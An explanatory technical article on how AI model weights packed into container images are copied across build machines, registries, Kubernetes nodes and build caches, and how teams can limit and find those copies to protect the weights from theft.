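# Model weights in container images: where the layers are copied and how long they last

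## What a container image is and how a model ends up inside one

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights are stored in one or more large files, and anyone who has those files can run the model. To offer the model to users, an operator needs the weights and a server program on the same machine, usually one with graphics processors (GPUs). Operators often deliver both in a container image, a package of files and settings that a computer uses to run a program in isolation from its other programs. Software companies have shipped ordinary programs this way for more than a decade. Their build tools, storage servers and caches copy images freely, because a nearby copy makes a program start sooner and a stray copy of ordinary software seldom does harm. If an image contains weights, these systems copy the weights too. Readable weights can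 therefore remain on a storage server, or on the disks of machines that ran the model months before, after the operator switches the model off.

### The parts of an image

Nearly all current tools use the same image format, published by the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry standards group. An image has one or more layers, a configuration file and a manifest, as Docker describes in *Why Docker Chose OCI Artifacts for AI Model Packaging*.

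A layer is one archive of file changes. The program that starts a container applies the layers in order to build the container's complete file tree. Under OCI's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset*, the part of the standard that defines layers, every added or modified file goes into the archive whole, so a one-byte correction to a large weights file adds a second full copy in a new layer. A later layer can also hide a file that an earlier layer still contains.

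The configuration file records the order of the layers and the command that starts the program. The manifest is a small text file that lists the configuration and the layers by size and digest. A digest is a short, fixed-length code computed from data of any size by a cryptographic hash function, usually SHA-256. Changing one bit of the data changes the code, so the digest serves as both a permanent address for the content and a check that it arrived intact. Docker has published the manifest of a packaged version of Gemma 3, a Google model, in its own close variant of the image format. The entry for the weights is three lines long and points to a file of 2,489,757,856 bytes.

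A registry is a server that stores and distributes images. It keeps each layer and configuration file as a blob, a piece of data identified by its digest, and groups images into repositories.

Operators with many machines usually run containers through Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns programs to machines. Each machine in the cluster is called a node. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that start together on a node. An agent on every node, the kubelet, starts the pods and requests their images. A separate program called the container runtime, such as the widely used containerd, downloads and unpacks the images and runs the containers. A pod's definition names its image by digest or by tag, a readable label such as v2 that points to a manifest. The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* warns that an owner can move a tag to a different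 image, whereas a digest always identifies the same content.

### One model from build to running server

Take a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, which makes a file of 14 GB. The build file that packs it can be three lines long:

```
FROM example/llm-server:1.4
COPY model.safetensors /models/
CMD ["serve", "/models/model.safetensors"]
```

The first line starts from an existing image that contains the server program. The second copies the weights into a new layer. The third records the start command in the configuration. When the build finishes, the build machine has two copies of the weights, one as the original file in the working directory and one as a layer in the build tool's storage.

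The team then uploads, or pushes, the image to a registry. The client sends the compressed layers that the registry does not already have, then the manifest with the tag v1. Weights contain very little repetition for compression to remove, and Docker calls the reduction in size negligible. The registry now holds a third copy of the weights, which takes up close to 14 GB.

Next an operator asks Kubernetes to run a pod from v1. Kubernetes picks a node, the kubelet there requests the image, and the runtime pulls it. *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (Vellore Rajakumar, Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes the sequence. For each layer, the runtime downloads the compressed bytes, checks them against the digest, decompresses the archive and unpacks the files into a local directory. The container cannot start until every layer has gone through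 all four steps. containerd writes the compressed layer to a store on the node's disk, then reads it back to unpack it, so the disk holds the weights both as a compressed blob and as an ordinary file. Pieces of the image also pass through memory. When the engineers pulled a 31.4 GiB image, containerd's memory use rose by 14.7 GiB, because pieces that arrived early were held there until the ones before them arrived.

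Finally, the runtime combines the unpacked layers into one file tree and starts the server, which loads the weights into main memory and then copies them to the GPU. The server needs no password or key to read the weights because they are now in a local file.

There are now five copies of the file on disk: two on the build machine, one in the registry and two on the node. Another copy is in memory while the server runs. According to the Kubernetes documentation, each node makes its pull decisions in isolation, so every node that runs the model downloads its own copy. With ten nodes, and a runtime that keeps the compressed blob after unpacking it, there are 23 copies on disk, totalling about 320 GB. If an image has a version tag such as v1, the kubelet by default skips the pull when the image is already on the node. This avoids a 14 GB download at every restart, but only because the node keeps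 the image after the pod stops.

### Content addressing and the life of a layer

Since a blob's address comes from its content, a registry needs only one copy of a layer, however many images use it. Suppose the team fixes a bug in the server program and publishes v2 with the weights layer unchanged. The manifests for v1 and v2 list the same digest for that layer. The registry stores only the new, small layers, and nodes that already have v1 download only those. If the team later deletes v1, the 14 GB weights layer remains because v2 still refers to it.

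A layer lasts as long as some manifest refers to it, and then until it is removed by garbage collection, the automatic deletion of data that a system counts as unused. Removing a tag may delete only the name and leave the manifest and layers in place. The build machine, the registry and each node keep separate records of what is in use, and each has its own cleanup process, with its own schedule or none, so weights deleted from the registry can remain on every node that pulled them.

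Layers with the same digest are identical, but the same weights can also appear in layers with different digests. OCI requires each archive entry to include the file's modification time, owner and permissions where the system supports them. Two people who pack the same weights file can therefore produce layers with different digests, and the registry will store both in full. Compression can also change the digest, because the registry's digest covers the compressed bytes. A second digest, the DiffID, covers the decompressed archive, so it doesn't depend on compression, but it still changes if a timestamp does. Docker avoided the problem in its own model format by storing the raw weights file without a name or timestamp, so identical model files always give identical blobs. In ordinary images, a search for one digest finds every image that reuses that layer but can miss the same weights packed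 separately.

### Compression without encryption

The OCI specification defines layers as tar archives, either uncompressed or compressed with gzip or zstd, and includes deprecated versions of all three for material that may not be redistributed. None of these types is encrypted. Almost every Linux system includes tools that open tar and gzip files, and anyone who can read the layer can extract the weights without a key, a GPU or a running container. A team that wants encrypted layers has to add separate tooling.

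The connection to the registry is normally encrypted, and cloud providers commonly encrypt their disks. These measures help against a wiretap or a stolen drive, but not against an administrator on the node or a client with a valid login, which receives the layer in readable form. Kubernetes advises operators with strict access needs to move sensitive data out of images and into a Secret, an object meant for data such as passwords. But a Secret is limited to 1 MiB, so it can't hold a 14 GB file.

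### Why the number of copies matters

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the usual source for the advice to keep few copies of a model. The report draws on the literature and on interviews with some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. One is to find an additional copy with weaker protection than the main one, such as a backup, a researcher's local copy or a leftover from training. The security team may not know such a copy exists. According to RAND, this route stays open even if the rest of the organisation's security is comprehensive.

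Its examples are Uber's database backups, which were kept in a less secure environment, and a stolen laptop with records on 17.5 million American veterans and service members. Neither involves model weights, so for models the advice rests on analogy and expert judgement. The analogy seems good, because a thief gains as much from a forgotten copy as from the one in production.

RAND turns the advice into requirements at several of its five security levels. Level 2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, allows weights only on servers with access control and encryption. The weights may not "become an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", and the organisation must either prevent stray copies or search for them regularly. A container image could comply if the registry and every node had the required protections.

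Level 3, meant to defend against criminal groups and insiders, is much harder to reconcile with ordinary image distribution. RAND accepts that production needs its own copy of the weights, but it wants copies kept in a few centrally managed locations, each full copy approved by several people, and no more than 20 people able to make one. Even authorised users should not be able to read the weights directly. In a Kubernetes cluster, whenever a pod is scheduled on a node that doesn't have the image, the node pulls a full copy without anyone's approval, and anyone with permission to pull the image can read the weights directly.

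Pulling an image can be much faster than copying weights from a server with restricted output. One arrangement that RAND suggests for researchers limits the output of a server holding weights to 400 KB per hour. At that rate, 14 GB would take 35,000 hours, or about four years. In a test by Vellore Rajakumar and colleagues, containerd pulled an image with 5 GiB of incompressible data in about 17 seconds, on a machine with a fast connection to a registry in the same region. At that speed, a 14 GB layer would take about 45 seconds.

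RAND also assumed that the size of frontier models, a terabyte or more, would make theft easier to notice. Size is less useful for detecting theft of smaller models in a busy cluster. The public machine-learning images that Vellore Rajakumar and colleagues measured were 9.1 to 48.5 GiB compressed, so one more 14 GB download is unlikely to stand out by volume alone.

RAND offers its levels for calibration, not as a standard. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND excludes models whose weights are already public, because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

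Later guidance takes a similar position. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, extends the framework to research ideas, which it describes as harder to protect than weights because an organisation can centralise weights on secured servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest security level, is stricter. It places every system with direct access to protected weights, including those that serve the model, in isolated enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only tested and signed software, and has a physical limit on outbound bandwidth. A registry that sent weights in images to several sites would break these rules. However, the draft is narrow in scope. It addresses state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, and its main use case is a laboratory that automates its own research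 rather than one that serves customers.

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that commercial serving has to spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant regions, while the weights stay unchanged across millions of requests. If the operator puts the weights inside the image, every new node gets another full, readable copy, and each copy stays useful to a thief for as long as the model is worth stealing.

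## Why teams put weights in images, and how the other ways of delivering a model compare

Putting the weights inside the serving image is the simplest way to get a model onto a node. A team can also pack them in a separate image, or keep them in a cloud object store such as Amazon S3 and have each pod download them as it starts. The methods differ in which program fetches the weights, which credential it uses and what stays on the node after the pod is gone.

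### Four delivery paths

When the weights are in the serving image, a single pull fetches both the server and the model, as in the 14 GB example above.

KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, also supports an arrangement it calls a modelcar, in which the team builds a second image that contains little besides the model. KServe's *Serving models with OCI images* gives a three-line build file that starts from a tiny Linux image, makes a directory and copies the model into it. KServe then runs this image as a sidecar, a helper container in the same pod as the server. The sidecar creates a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) and stays running. Each container's processes are visible to the others in the pod, so the server can follow the link into the sidecar's file tree and read the weights there without making another copy.

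An image volume gives the same result without the helper. The pod's definition names a model image and a directory, and the image's contents appear in that directory as read-only files. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for the feature, includes model weights among the intended uses. The runtime pulls and stores the model image like any other, with the same registry login, and the kubelet's ordinary garbage collection eventually removes it. The feature first appeared in Kubernetes 1.31 and has been stable since 1.36, where it is on by default, according to Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*.

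KServe traditionally loads models from object storage. Before the server starts, an init container called the storage initializer downloads the model to a temporary volume that belongs to the pod, then exits. It needs a credential for the storage service, not the registry. For S3, KServe accepts either an access key in a Kubernetes Secret or a cloud role attached to the pod's service account, the identity under which the pod runs.

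| Delivery path | What fetches the weights | Credential | What stays on the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the serving image | Container runtime | Registry login | The full image, until garbage collection |
| Modelcar | Container runtime | Registry login | The model image, until garbage collection |
| Image volume | Container runtime | Registry login | The model image, until garbage collection |
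| Object storage | Init container in the pod | Storage key or cloud role | Nothing by default |

The last row applies only if the operator keeps the default. In AWS's *Deploy models from local NVMe storage using kubectl*, the init container checks the node's own disk for the model and downloads it from S3 only if it is missing. Like an image cache, this saves time by avoiding repeat downloads, and it leaves the model on the disk as a readable file.

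### Why images appeal to operators

Most teams that run Kubernetes already have a registry, with logins, version labels and people who know how to operate it. In *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026) contrast this with the ad hoc scripts, manual copies between storage buckets and unsecured shared file systems often used to move weights. Qi and Zhang help maintain tools the article recommends, including Harbor, an open-source registry. Harbor can let one group upload models and another only download them, and it logs every upload, download and deletion. This improves on a shared folder, but the log covers only the registry, so it has no entry for a pod that starts from a copy already on the node.

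Images also make it easier to check that a node is running the right model. An image's digest fixes its content, and the cluster can also reject a pod unless a trusted party has signed its image. A plain download has no equivalent check. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that if an attacker replaces the file in a storage bucket, the pod starts anyway and serves the replacement. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's init container compare the file's hash with an expected value. In tests with 140 GB of data, computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Computing it afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read all the data back from disk. If KServe adopts the proposal, object storage will be at much less of a disadvantage for verifying models.

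Object storage has one advantage over images for keeping weights secret. Kliukovkin describes a recent addition to KServe that lets the init container decrypt a model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware shields from the administrator. The feature works with object storage and similar sources but not with images. An image volume bypasses the init container, so a team that wants encrypted weights there has to decrypt them some other way.

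### How much time a retained copy saves

The main attraction of images is a faster start, which Kliukovkin measured using KServe on a single cloud machine with 32 GB of memory. The same machine hosted the registry and the object store. Kliukovkin padded tiny working models with random data to make artifacts of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with one, seven and seventy billion weights at two bytes each. A cold start began with no copy of the model image on the node, and a warm start began with one in place. Object storage had no copy to reuse, so its warm start was another download. The figures are median seconds from the start of the deployment to the first prediction, over ten runs, or five at 140 GB.

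| Delivery path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | Cold | 38.6 | 443.4 | 4,585.5 |
| Image volume | Warm | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Modelcar | Cold | 59.6 | 363.3 | 4,603.0 |
| Modelcar | Warm | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Object storage | Cold | 39.6 | 137.8 | 2,318.8 |
| Object storage | Repeated download | 30.0 | 128.4 | 2,441.6 |

A warm start from an image volume took under 12 seconds at every size, since no weights had to be moved. Downloading 140 GB again took nearly 41 minutes, or 208 times as long. But the first pull at 140 GB took about twice as long as a plain download by an init container, because containerd writes the weights to disk twice and the init container writes them only once.

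The saving comes from the copy on the disk, not from the image format. Kliukovkin left out LocalModelCache, an optional KServe feature that places models from object storage on nodes in advance, so the factor of 208 comes from comparing a cache with no cache. An operator who deleted the model image whenever its pod stopped would lose the whole benefit and wait for the slower first pull every time, which makes it hard to have both quick restarts and few copies.

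Kliukovkin concludes that images are faster for any node that will start the same model more than once. The medians support this at 140 GB, where two starts on the same node take 4,597 seconds with an image volume and 4,760 with downloads. They don't support it at 14 GB, where the image volume is slower on the first pull and its total time does not catch up until the fourth start. Kliukovkin notes that the object store was serving the 14 GB file partly from memory, which made downloads faster than they would usually be, so in practice the image might catch up sooner.

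The absolute times depend heavily on the disk, which was slow. It could move 125 MiB per second, so writing 140 GB once took about 18 minutes. At the speed Vellore Rajakumar and colleagues recorded, a 14 GB pull would take 45 seconds and a 140 GB pull under eight minutes. The cold start with a 14 GB image volume took roughly ten times as long as that 14 GB pull. Keeping a copy would still save time, but an operator with fast disks and a good network would lose less time by deleting it.

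There are other reasons not to rely on the exact ratios. Kliukovkin tested one node on a local network, with each model in a single layer, and did not measure how long a real server takes to load weights onto a GPU. The paper discloses that Kliukovkin also wrote KServe's support for image volumes, and Kliukovkin has published the test code and raw data. I still expect the central result to hold, because start time should not depend on the size of the weights when no weights are moved.

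Disk use was less one-sided than the timings. A cold start with an image permanently added about the size of the artifact to the node's image store. That is one copy; containerd leaves two if it keeps the compressed blob after unpacking. With object storage, every running pod had its own full copy. Three pods serving the 140 GB model on one node would need 420 GB, whereas with an image volume they could share one copy. Downloading from object storage can therefore put more copies on a node while the model is in use, but leave fewer after it stops.

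### What vendors and open-source projects do

Vendors give conflicting advice. *Application Scaling and Performance*, AWS's guide for customers of its managed Kubernetes service, lists packing weights into the serving image last among its options. AWS says this makes deployments reproducible and avoids a separate loading step, but recommends it only for smaller models that rarely change. Large images are slow to build and upload, every model update needs a new image, and registry download speed becomes a limit. For large models that are updated often, AWS suggests starting with runtime downloads.

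The same guidance suggests that customers whose images are very large anyway either pull them onto every node in advance or create new nodes from a snapshot of a disk that already has them. If the images contain weights, the snapshot is another full copy, and neither the registry nor any node's kubelet has a record of it.

NVIDIA keeps weights out of the images for NIM, its line of packaged model servers. According to NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment*, which covers NIM 2.0.5, the model-specific container includes a description of the model but not the weights. At startup, the server loads the weights from a cache or, if they aren't there, downloads them with a key for NVIDIA's model catalogue. The cache is on a volume outside the container and remains after the container stops.

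For machines with no internet connection, NVIDIA tells customers to download the model elsewhere and transfer it, for instance as an archive or on a USB drive. The isolated server then starts without any key. By then the weights may be in the download cache, in a second directory prepared for the transfer, on the drive and on the isolated machine, so keeping weights out of an image does not by itself limit the number of copies.

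Doubleword, which sells software for running language models, takes the opposite approach. Its *Faster Model Loading* offers ready-made images that contain popular models, along with a scheduled job that pulls chosen images to all worker nodes, every hour in the example settings. A node can therefore hold a model it has never run. In the sample configuration, an init container also copies the weights into a temporary volume for the server, so a running pod adds a second copy to the one in the image cache. Secrecy is not a concern for the example model, Gemma 3, because its weights are already public, but a team that used the same setup for a private model would copy its weights to every worker node.

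Red Hat's *Storing models* recommends using model images to avoid repeated downloads and save disk space. According to *Using AI models*, Red Hat tests and supports only the modelcar format for MicroShift, its small version of Kubernetes for devices outside the data centre.

*ML in a Box* (Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,993 build files from 392 open-source machine-learning projects on public code sites. The researchers tried to build 1,803 of them and succeeded with 739. Training images were the largest, with a median size of 17.25 GB. Serving images had a median of 1.72 GB, including all the software. A model with one billion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 GB, so the typical serving image in the sample can't contain a large language model at that precision. The largest serving image was 34.9 GB, which is big enough to hold one.

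Jebari and colleagues examined 377 changes to build files in 29 projects that reused earlier build work unusually well. In five cases, developers took the weights out of a serving image and loaded them at startup instead. In five others, all for training, they kept the model download in the build but moved it to an early step, so that later code changes would not trigger it again. Both changes make builds faster, but the second leaves the weights in the image. The study did not count how many images contained weights. Its sample is small and the projects are public, so it is weak evidence about companies with models to protect.

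### Separate model images and artifacts

Teams that want to keep using a registry increasingly store the model separately from the server, mostly to avoid rebuilding one when only the other has changed. Bartolomeo, Asadi and colleagues note in *On-Demand Container Partitioning for Distributed ML* that with the weights inside the serving image, every retraining means another build, and that some small models on edge devices need retraining as often as every 30 to 50 seconds. A security fix to the server software can also force a rebuild of every image that includes a model.

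KAITO, an open-source tool for running language models on Kubernetes, separated the model weights from the server image. KAITO's *Model As OCI Artifacts* reports that build work for large models such as Falcon-40B fell from nearly two hours to minutes. Separation also helps security, because the team can put the model in its own repository and restrict who may pull it, while developers continue to use the server image freely. With fewer rebuilds, the same weights are also less likely to be left on a build machine or in a new layer with a different digest.

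The separate package can also be an OCI artifact, which is any content that a registry stores using the image format, whether or not a computer can run it. ModelPack, a format from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes, packages models as OCI artifacts. Its manifest looks much like an image's, but labels each blob as weights, configuration, code or documentation. In an example from Qi and colleagues, two of the blobs are weights files of 4.3 and 5.0 GB, stored in raw form. Another file records the model's architecture, family and file format.

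Docker's model format follows the same plan but uses different labels, according to CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026). Cog, another packaging tool, uses a third set, according to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev. The labels make models easier to find than a weights file in an ordinary layer, but only if the searcher knows all the formats in use. An inventory that covers only runnable images could miss all the models packaged in these formats.

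The weights artifact still remains in the registry under its own manifest, as readable as an ordinary layer. Whether it also stays on the node depends on what fetches it. If the runtime pulls it for an image volume, it enters the node's image cache like any other image. KAITO instead uses an init container, which bypasses the runtime's cache, but on nodes with fast local disks KAITO keeps its own cache of the weights to speed up loading. KServe's developers are reviewing a variant, also written by Kliukovkin, in which the init container pulls a model image from the registry for each new pod and leaves no cache. This keeps the registry's versioning but requires a full download every time.

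Tools built for very large models can spread copies even faster. Qi and colleagues describe how Harbor can work with Dragonfly, which lets nodes pass pieces of a download to one another, to place a model on chosen nodes before anyone starts a pod there. In their example, 500 nodes download a 1 TB model, which leaves 500 TB of weights on the cluster's disks, all from one artifact in the registry.

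### Frontier laboratories

These sources give little direct evidence about the companies with the most valuable weights. AWS, NVIDIA and Red Hat write for customers who run models on their own clusters, and Kliukovkin studied an open-source platform. None of them describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google moves weights to its production servers, or whether it uses container images to do so.

A model's size is only weak evidence of whether a laboratory keeps its weights in a container registry. Qi and colleagues put the largest multimodal models above 1 TB, and AWS's warning about registry speed would apply especially to models that large. KAITO downloads some models directly from the model-sharing site Hugging Face because they exceed registries' size limits. A laboratory might therefore keep its weights in object storage or a system of its own. But Qi and colleagues designed their method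 for models of this size, so a terabyte of weights does not rule out a registry.

In the security literature, RAND and the SL5 draft set out how a laboratory should restrict copies of its weights, but they do not report how any laboratory delivers them. The risks of image delivery are clearest for companies that serve their own private or fine-tuned models with standard Kubernetes tools. Assessing those risks for a frontier laboratory would require establishing first whether its servers fetch weights through a registry, and then whether they keep a copy afterwards.

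## Building the image: deleted files that remain in layers, and build caches

A team that serves its model from object storage can still leave the weights in an image by accident. Some builds need a model only briefly, for example to convert it to another format or check that the server can load it, and then delete it. The file is no longer visible in the running container, but it remains in the image. A better build file keeps the weights out of the image, though the build tool may still hold them in its cache for months.

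### How a layer records a deletion

To make a layer, a build tool compares the file tree before and after a build step and archives the differences. For a deleted file, OCI requires a whiteout, an empty file named `.wh.` followed by the deleted file's name. When the container runtime stacks the layers, it hides both the whiteout and the matching file from the lower layers. If a step empties a directory, the tool can instead use a single marker, `.wh..wh..opq`, which hides everything the lower layers put there. Neither marker changes the lower layers, so the deleted files remain in them.

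Suppose a team wants to publish only a compressed version of the 14 GB model, with four bits per weight instead of sixteen. The compressed file is 3.5 GB. In this build file, `shrink` stands for any conversion program:

```
FROM example/llm-server:1.4
RUN mkdir /models
COPY model.safetensors /models/
RUN cd /models && shrink model.safetensors small.bin && rm model.safetensors
```

| Step | What its layers contain | Size |
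|---|---|---|
| 1. FROM | The server program | Same as the base image |
| 2. RUN | An empty directory | Almost nothing |
| 3. COPY | `model.safetensors` | 14 GB |
| 4. RUN | `small.bin` and the whiteout `.wh.model.safetensors` | 3.5 GB |

Listing `/models` in the running container shows only `small.bin`. The image is still 17.5 GB plus the server, and every node that runs it also downloads and unpacks the original model.

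Anyone with permission to pull the image can recover the deleted file without starting a container. *Fresh from the docks*, by the security company GitGuardian, explains that the manifest gives each layer's size and the configuration file shows which build instruction produced it. Reading these few kilobytes is enough to identify a 14 GB layer made by a COPY instruction. The whiteout hides the file only when a program applies the layers in order, so downloading that one layer and opening it with tar gives the complete file. Whiteouts also contain the names of deleted files, so a team can quickly check its own images for deleted models.

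Developers make the same mistake with passwords. Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks* describes a common build file that copies in `.npmrc` and deletes it in the next instruction. This settings file can contain a login for a JavaScript package registry, and anyone who pulls the image can retrieve that login.

If one step both creates and deletes a file, the file is in neither of the trees that the build tool compares, so it never enters a layer. A RUN instruction can therefore safely download a model, convert it and delete the original. This doesn't work with COPY, which is always a step of its own. For a file already on the build machine, the team can use a temporary mount, which lets a single step read the file without copying it into the image:

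```
RUN --mount=type=bind,source=model.safetensors,target=/tmp/model.safetensors \
    shrink /tmp/model.safetensors /models/small.bin
```

A build that downloads a private model also needs a credential. Docker's *Cache storage backends* warns that passing credentials through `COPY` or build arguments (`ARG`) can leak them. It recommends the `--secret` option, which makes the credential available to the chosen step without saving it in a layer.

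### Multi-stage builds

A build file can have several FROM lines. Each starts a new stage with its own file tree, and by default only the last stage becomes the image. A file from an earlier stage gets into the image only if an instruction copies it there:

```
FROM example/llm-server:1.4 AS prepare
COPY model.safetensors /work/
RUN shrink /work/model.safetensors /work/small.bin

FROM example/llm-server:1.4
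COPY --from=prepare /work/small.bin /models/
```

The published image contains the server and the 3.5 GB file. None of its layers contains the original, so nobody can recover the original by pulling the image.

The builder, the program that carries out the build, still had to run the first stage. Docker's builder, BuildKit, saves the result of each step so that a later build can skip that step. It also saves the build context, the files it receives at the start of a build. Until the first cleanup, the saved context can be a third copy of the original model on the build machine, besides the working file and the COPY layer.

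According to Jebari and colleagues, a builder can reuse a saved step only if the preceding layer and the text of the instruction are unchanged and, for a COPY, the digests of the copied files are too. If the team edits only the last stage, BuildKit reuses the first, and the 14 GB layer counts as recently used. If the team replaces the model, BuildKit makes a new layer and leaves the old one in the cache, so a builder that handles regular model updates accumulates past versions.

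### Build caches and their default limits

BuildKit always keeps a cache on its own disk. A team can also export a copy to a registry, a cloud storage service or a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests code after each change. The defaults below come from Docker's and GitHub's documentation.

| Cache | Default size limit | Default expiry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's disk, with Docker Desktop | 20 GB | 60 days without use, if the cache is over its limit | Administrators of the machine |
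| Builder's disk, with a separate BuildKit builder | 100 GB or 60% of the disk, whichever is lower | 60 days without use, if the cache is over its limit | Administrators of the machine |
| Cache exported to a registry | None set by BuildKit | None set by BuildKit | Anyone who can pull from that repository |
| GitHub Actions cache | 10 GB per code repository | Seven days without use | Anyone with read access to the code repository |

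Docker's 60-day rule removes unused build cache only when the cache also exceeds a size threshold. *Build garbage collection* gives this condition in its detailed settings, but its initial summary mentions only the 60 days. The threshold is 20 GB in Docker Desktop, the version for developers' own computers, and normally 100 GB for a separately configured builder. The cache on a little-used builder may never reach its threshold, even with a 14 GB weights layer in it, and the layer can then stay indefinitely. On a busier machine, a 100 GB limit leaves room for about seven versions of the model, so a team that builds a new version every month could still have weights from half a year ago.

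Docker removes unused build contexts sooner than layers. On a separate builder, once the cache exceeds 512 MB, BuildKit removes contexts that no build has used for 48 hours. The temporary mount shown earlier also helps here because it reads the model from the context and doesn't create a 14 GB layer that would fall under the 60-day rule.

People who can submit builds to a shared builder may be able to get weights from its cache even if they aren't administrators. They gain little from a cached COPY step, because they must already have the file to match its digest. But suppose a RUN step downloaded a private model using a temporary credential. Under the matching rules that Jebari and colleagues describe, another user can submit the same build file to the same builder and reuse the saved result without supplying the credential. A team can prevent this by using a separate builder for private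 models and limiting access to people who are allowed to have the weights.

A separate builder can also have its own expiry rules. Shortening the time limit is not enough, because the size condition would still apply. A stricter rule, modelled on Docker's rule for build contexts, could look like this in BuildKit's configuration file:

```
[[worker.oci.gcpolicy]]
  all = true
  keepDuration = "24h"
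  maxUsedSpace = "1GB"
```

Once the cache passes 1 GB, BuildKit can remove anything unused for 24 hours. The line `all = true` extends the rule to records that BuildKit would otherwise protect. Clearing the cache slows the team's builds. Jebari and colleagues found that 44.4% of code changes in their sample of machine-learning projects triggered a rebuild, and that a build without a cache took just under nine minutes on average. That delay seems acceptable for a stage that handles private weights, especially as the server software can use a different builder that keeps its cache longer.

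#### Caches exported to a registry

CI services often start each build on a fresh machine, so the local cache disappears afterwards. Docker calls an external cache almost essential in that setting. BuildKit can place the cache inside the published image, upload it to the registry as a separate image, or write it to a directory. Docker also lists Amazon S3 and Azure storage as destinations.

A separate cache image has two export modes. The default, `min`, exports only the layers in the finished image, while `max` exports the layers from every step, including the early stages. With the two-stage build above, `min` uploads the 3.5 GB compressed model, and `max` also uploads the 14 GB original. Anyone who can pull the `max` cache image can then get the original, even though the published image doesn't contain it.

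The `max` mode can avoid repeating the slow conversion step, and Docker recommends trying both modes to see which works better. A team with private weights in an early build stage should use `min`, or restrict the cache repository as tightly as it would restrict the model. It should also include that repository in any search for leftover copies. The original model's layer is not in the manifest of any released image, so a list of digests compiled from releases will miss it.

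BuildKit replaces the old cache when it exports a new one to the same location. Docker's example uses a separate location for each branch, so when developers finish with a branch, its cache stays until someone deletes it or the registry's cleanup rules remove it. Even when a cache is overwritten, its layers may remain in the registry, depending on how the registry handles deletion.

#### Hosted CI caches

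BuildKit can export layers to the cache in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. A 14 GB layer exceeds the cache's default limit. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, the service still saves the new data, then deletes the least recently used entries until the total is below the limit. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced that checks would run hourly instead of daily, starting that November. The 14 GB layer should then be gone within about an hour, whereas the 3.5 GB version would fit.

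Administrators have been able to raise both the size limit and the seven-day limit since late 2025 (GitHub, 2025). Each use restarts the seven days, so a project that builds every few days can keep the same layer for as long as its builds use it.

The larger problem is who can read the cache. The *Dependency caching reference* warns that anyone who can read a code repository can open a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and read the cache through it. That page describes a version of GitHub's self-hosted server that GitHub retired in July 2026, but GitHub's current guide, *Dependency caching*, also tells users never to store sensitive data in a cache. The warning applies to everyone with a GitHub account if the repository is public, and in a company's private repository it can apply to many developers who have no permission to pull the model's image.

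A build can restore caches from its own branch and the default branch, and a pull request build can also restore them from the branch it proposes to change, but neither can read caches from unrelated branches. Weights cached by a build on the default branch are therefore the most exposed.

In June 2026, GitHub stopped builds that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's cache. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) explains that outsiders could sometimes plant altered files there, which a trusted build would later run. Outsider-triggered builds can still read the cache, so the change protects against tampering but doesn't make cached weights any more private.

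#### Persistent build machines

Some teams run builds on their own machines, often because they need a GPU or want to avoid repeated downloads. These machines keep the local BuildKit cache between builds, and may also keep finished images, source files in the working directory and models that a script downloaded outside the build. Docker's expiry rules for the build cache don't cover those other files. If several projects share the machine, a job that can control Docker can usually read every project's files, because controlling Docker normally amounts to having administrator access.

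Using a fresh machine for each build avoids these leftovers if the build does not export its cache. For private models, a team could run the stage that handles the weights on a temporary machine without exporting its cache, and use ordinary caching for the other stages.

### Files that builders did not mean to include

Many build files contain the line `COPY . .`, which copies the whole build directory into the image. In a machine-learning project, that directory may include checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training), test models or an old download. Developers often tell Git to ignore such files because they are too large for it, but Docker uses a separate list, `.dockerignore`. Lines such as `*.safetensors` and `checkpoints/` in this list keep matching files out of the build context (the files sent to the builder), so they reach neither the image nor the builder's cache.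 The list has no effect on a model downloaded during the build.

No survey shows how often builders include weights by mistake, but several have counted passwords and keys. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and from 8,076 private registries that anyone on the internet could read. After removing test keys and examples, they found secrets in 8.5% of the images: 52,107 private keys and 3,158 credentials for online services.

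The rate was 9.0% on Docker Hub and 6.3% on the private registries. The researchers suggest that people who run their own registries may understand security better. The scanning method could also explain some of the gap, because the team searched every layer of the Docker Hub images but only a random selection of layers from the private registries, up to 250 MB per registry in each of two scans.

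Most service credentials in the study came from files that the builder copied into the image, which is also how stray weights would get in. Private keys mostly came from commands that ran during the build. In 30% of cases, the command installed a remote-login server, whose installer automatically generates a key, so those builders might not have known they were publishing one.

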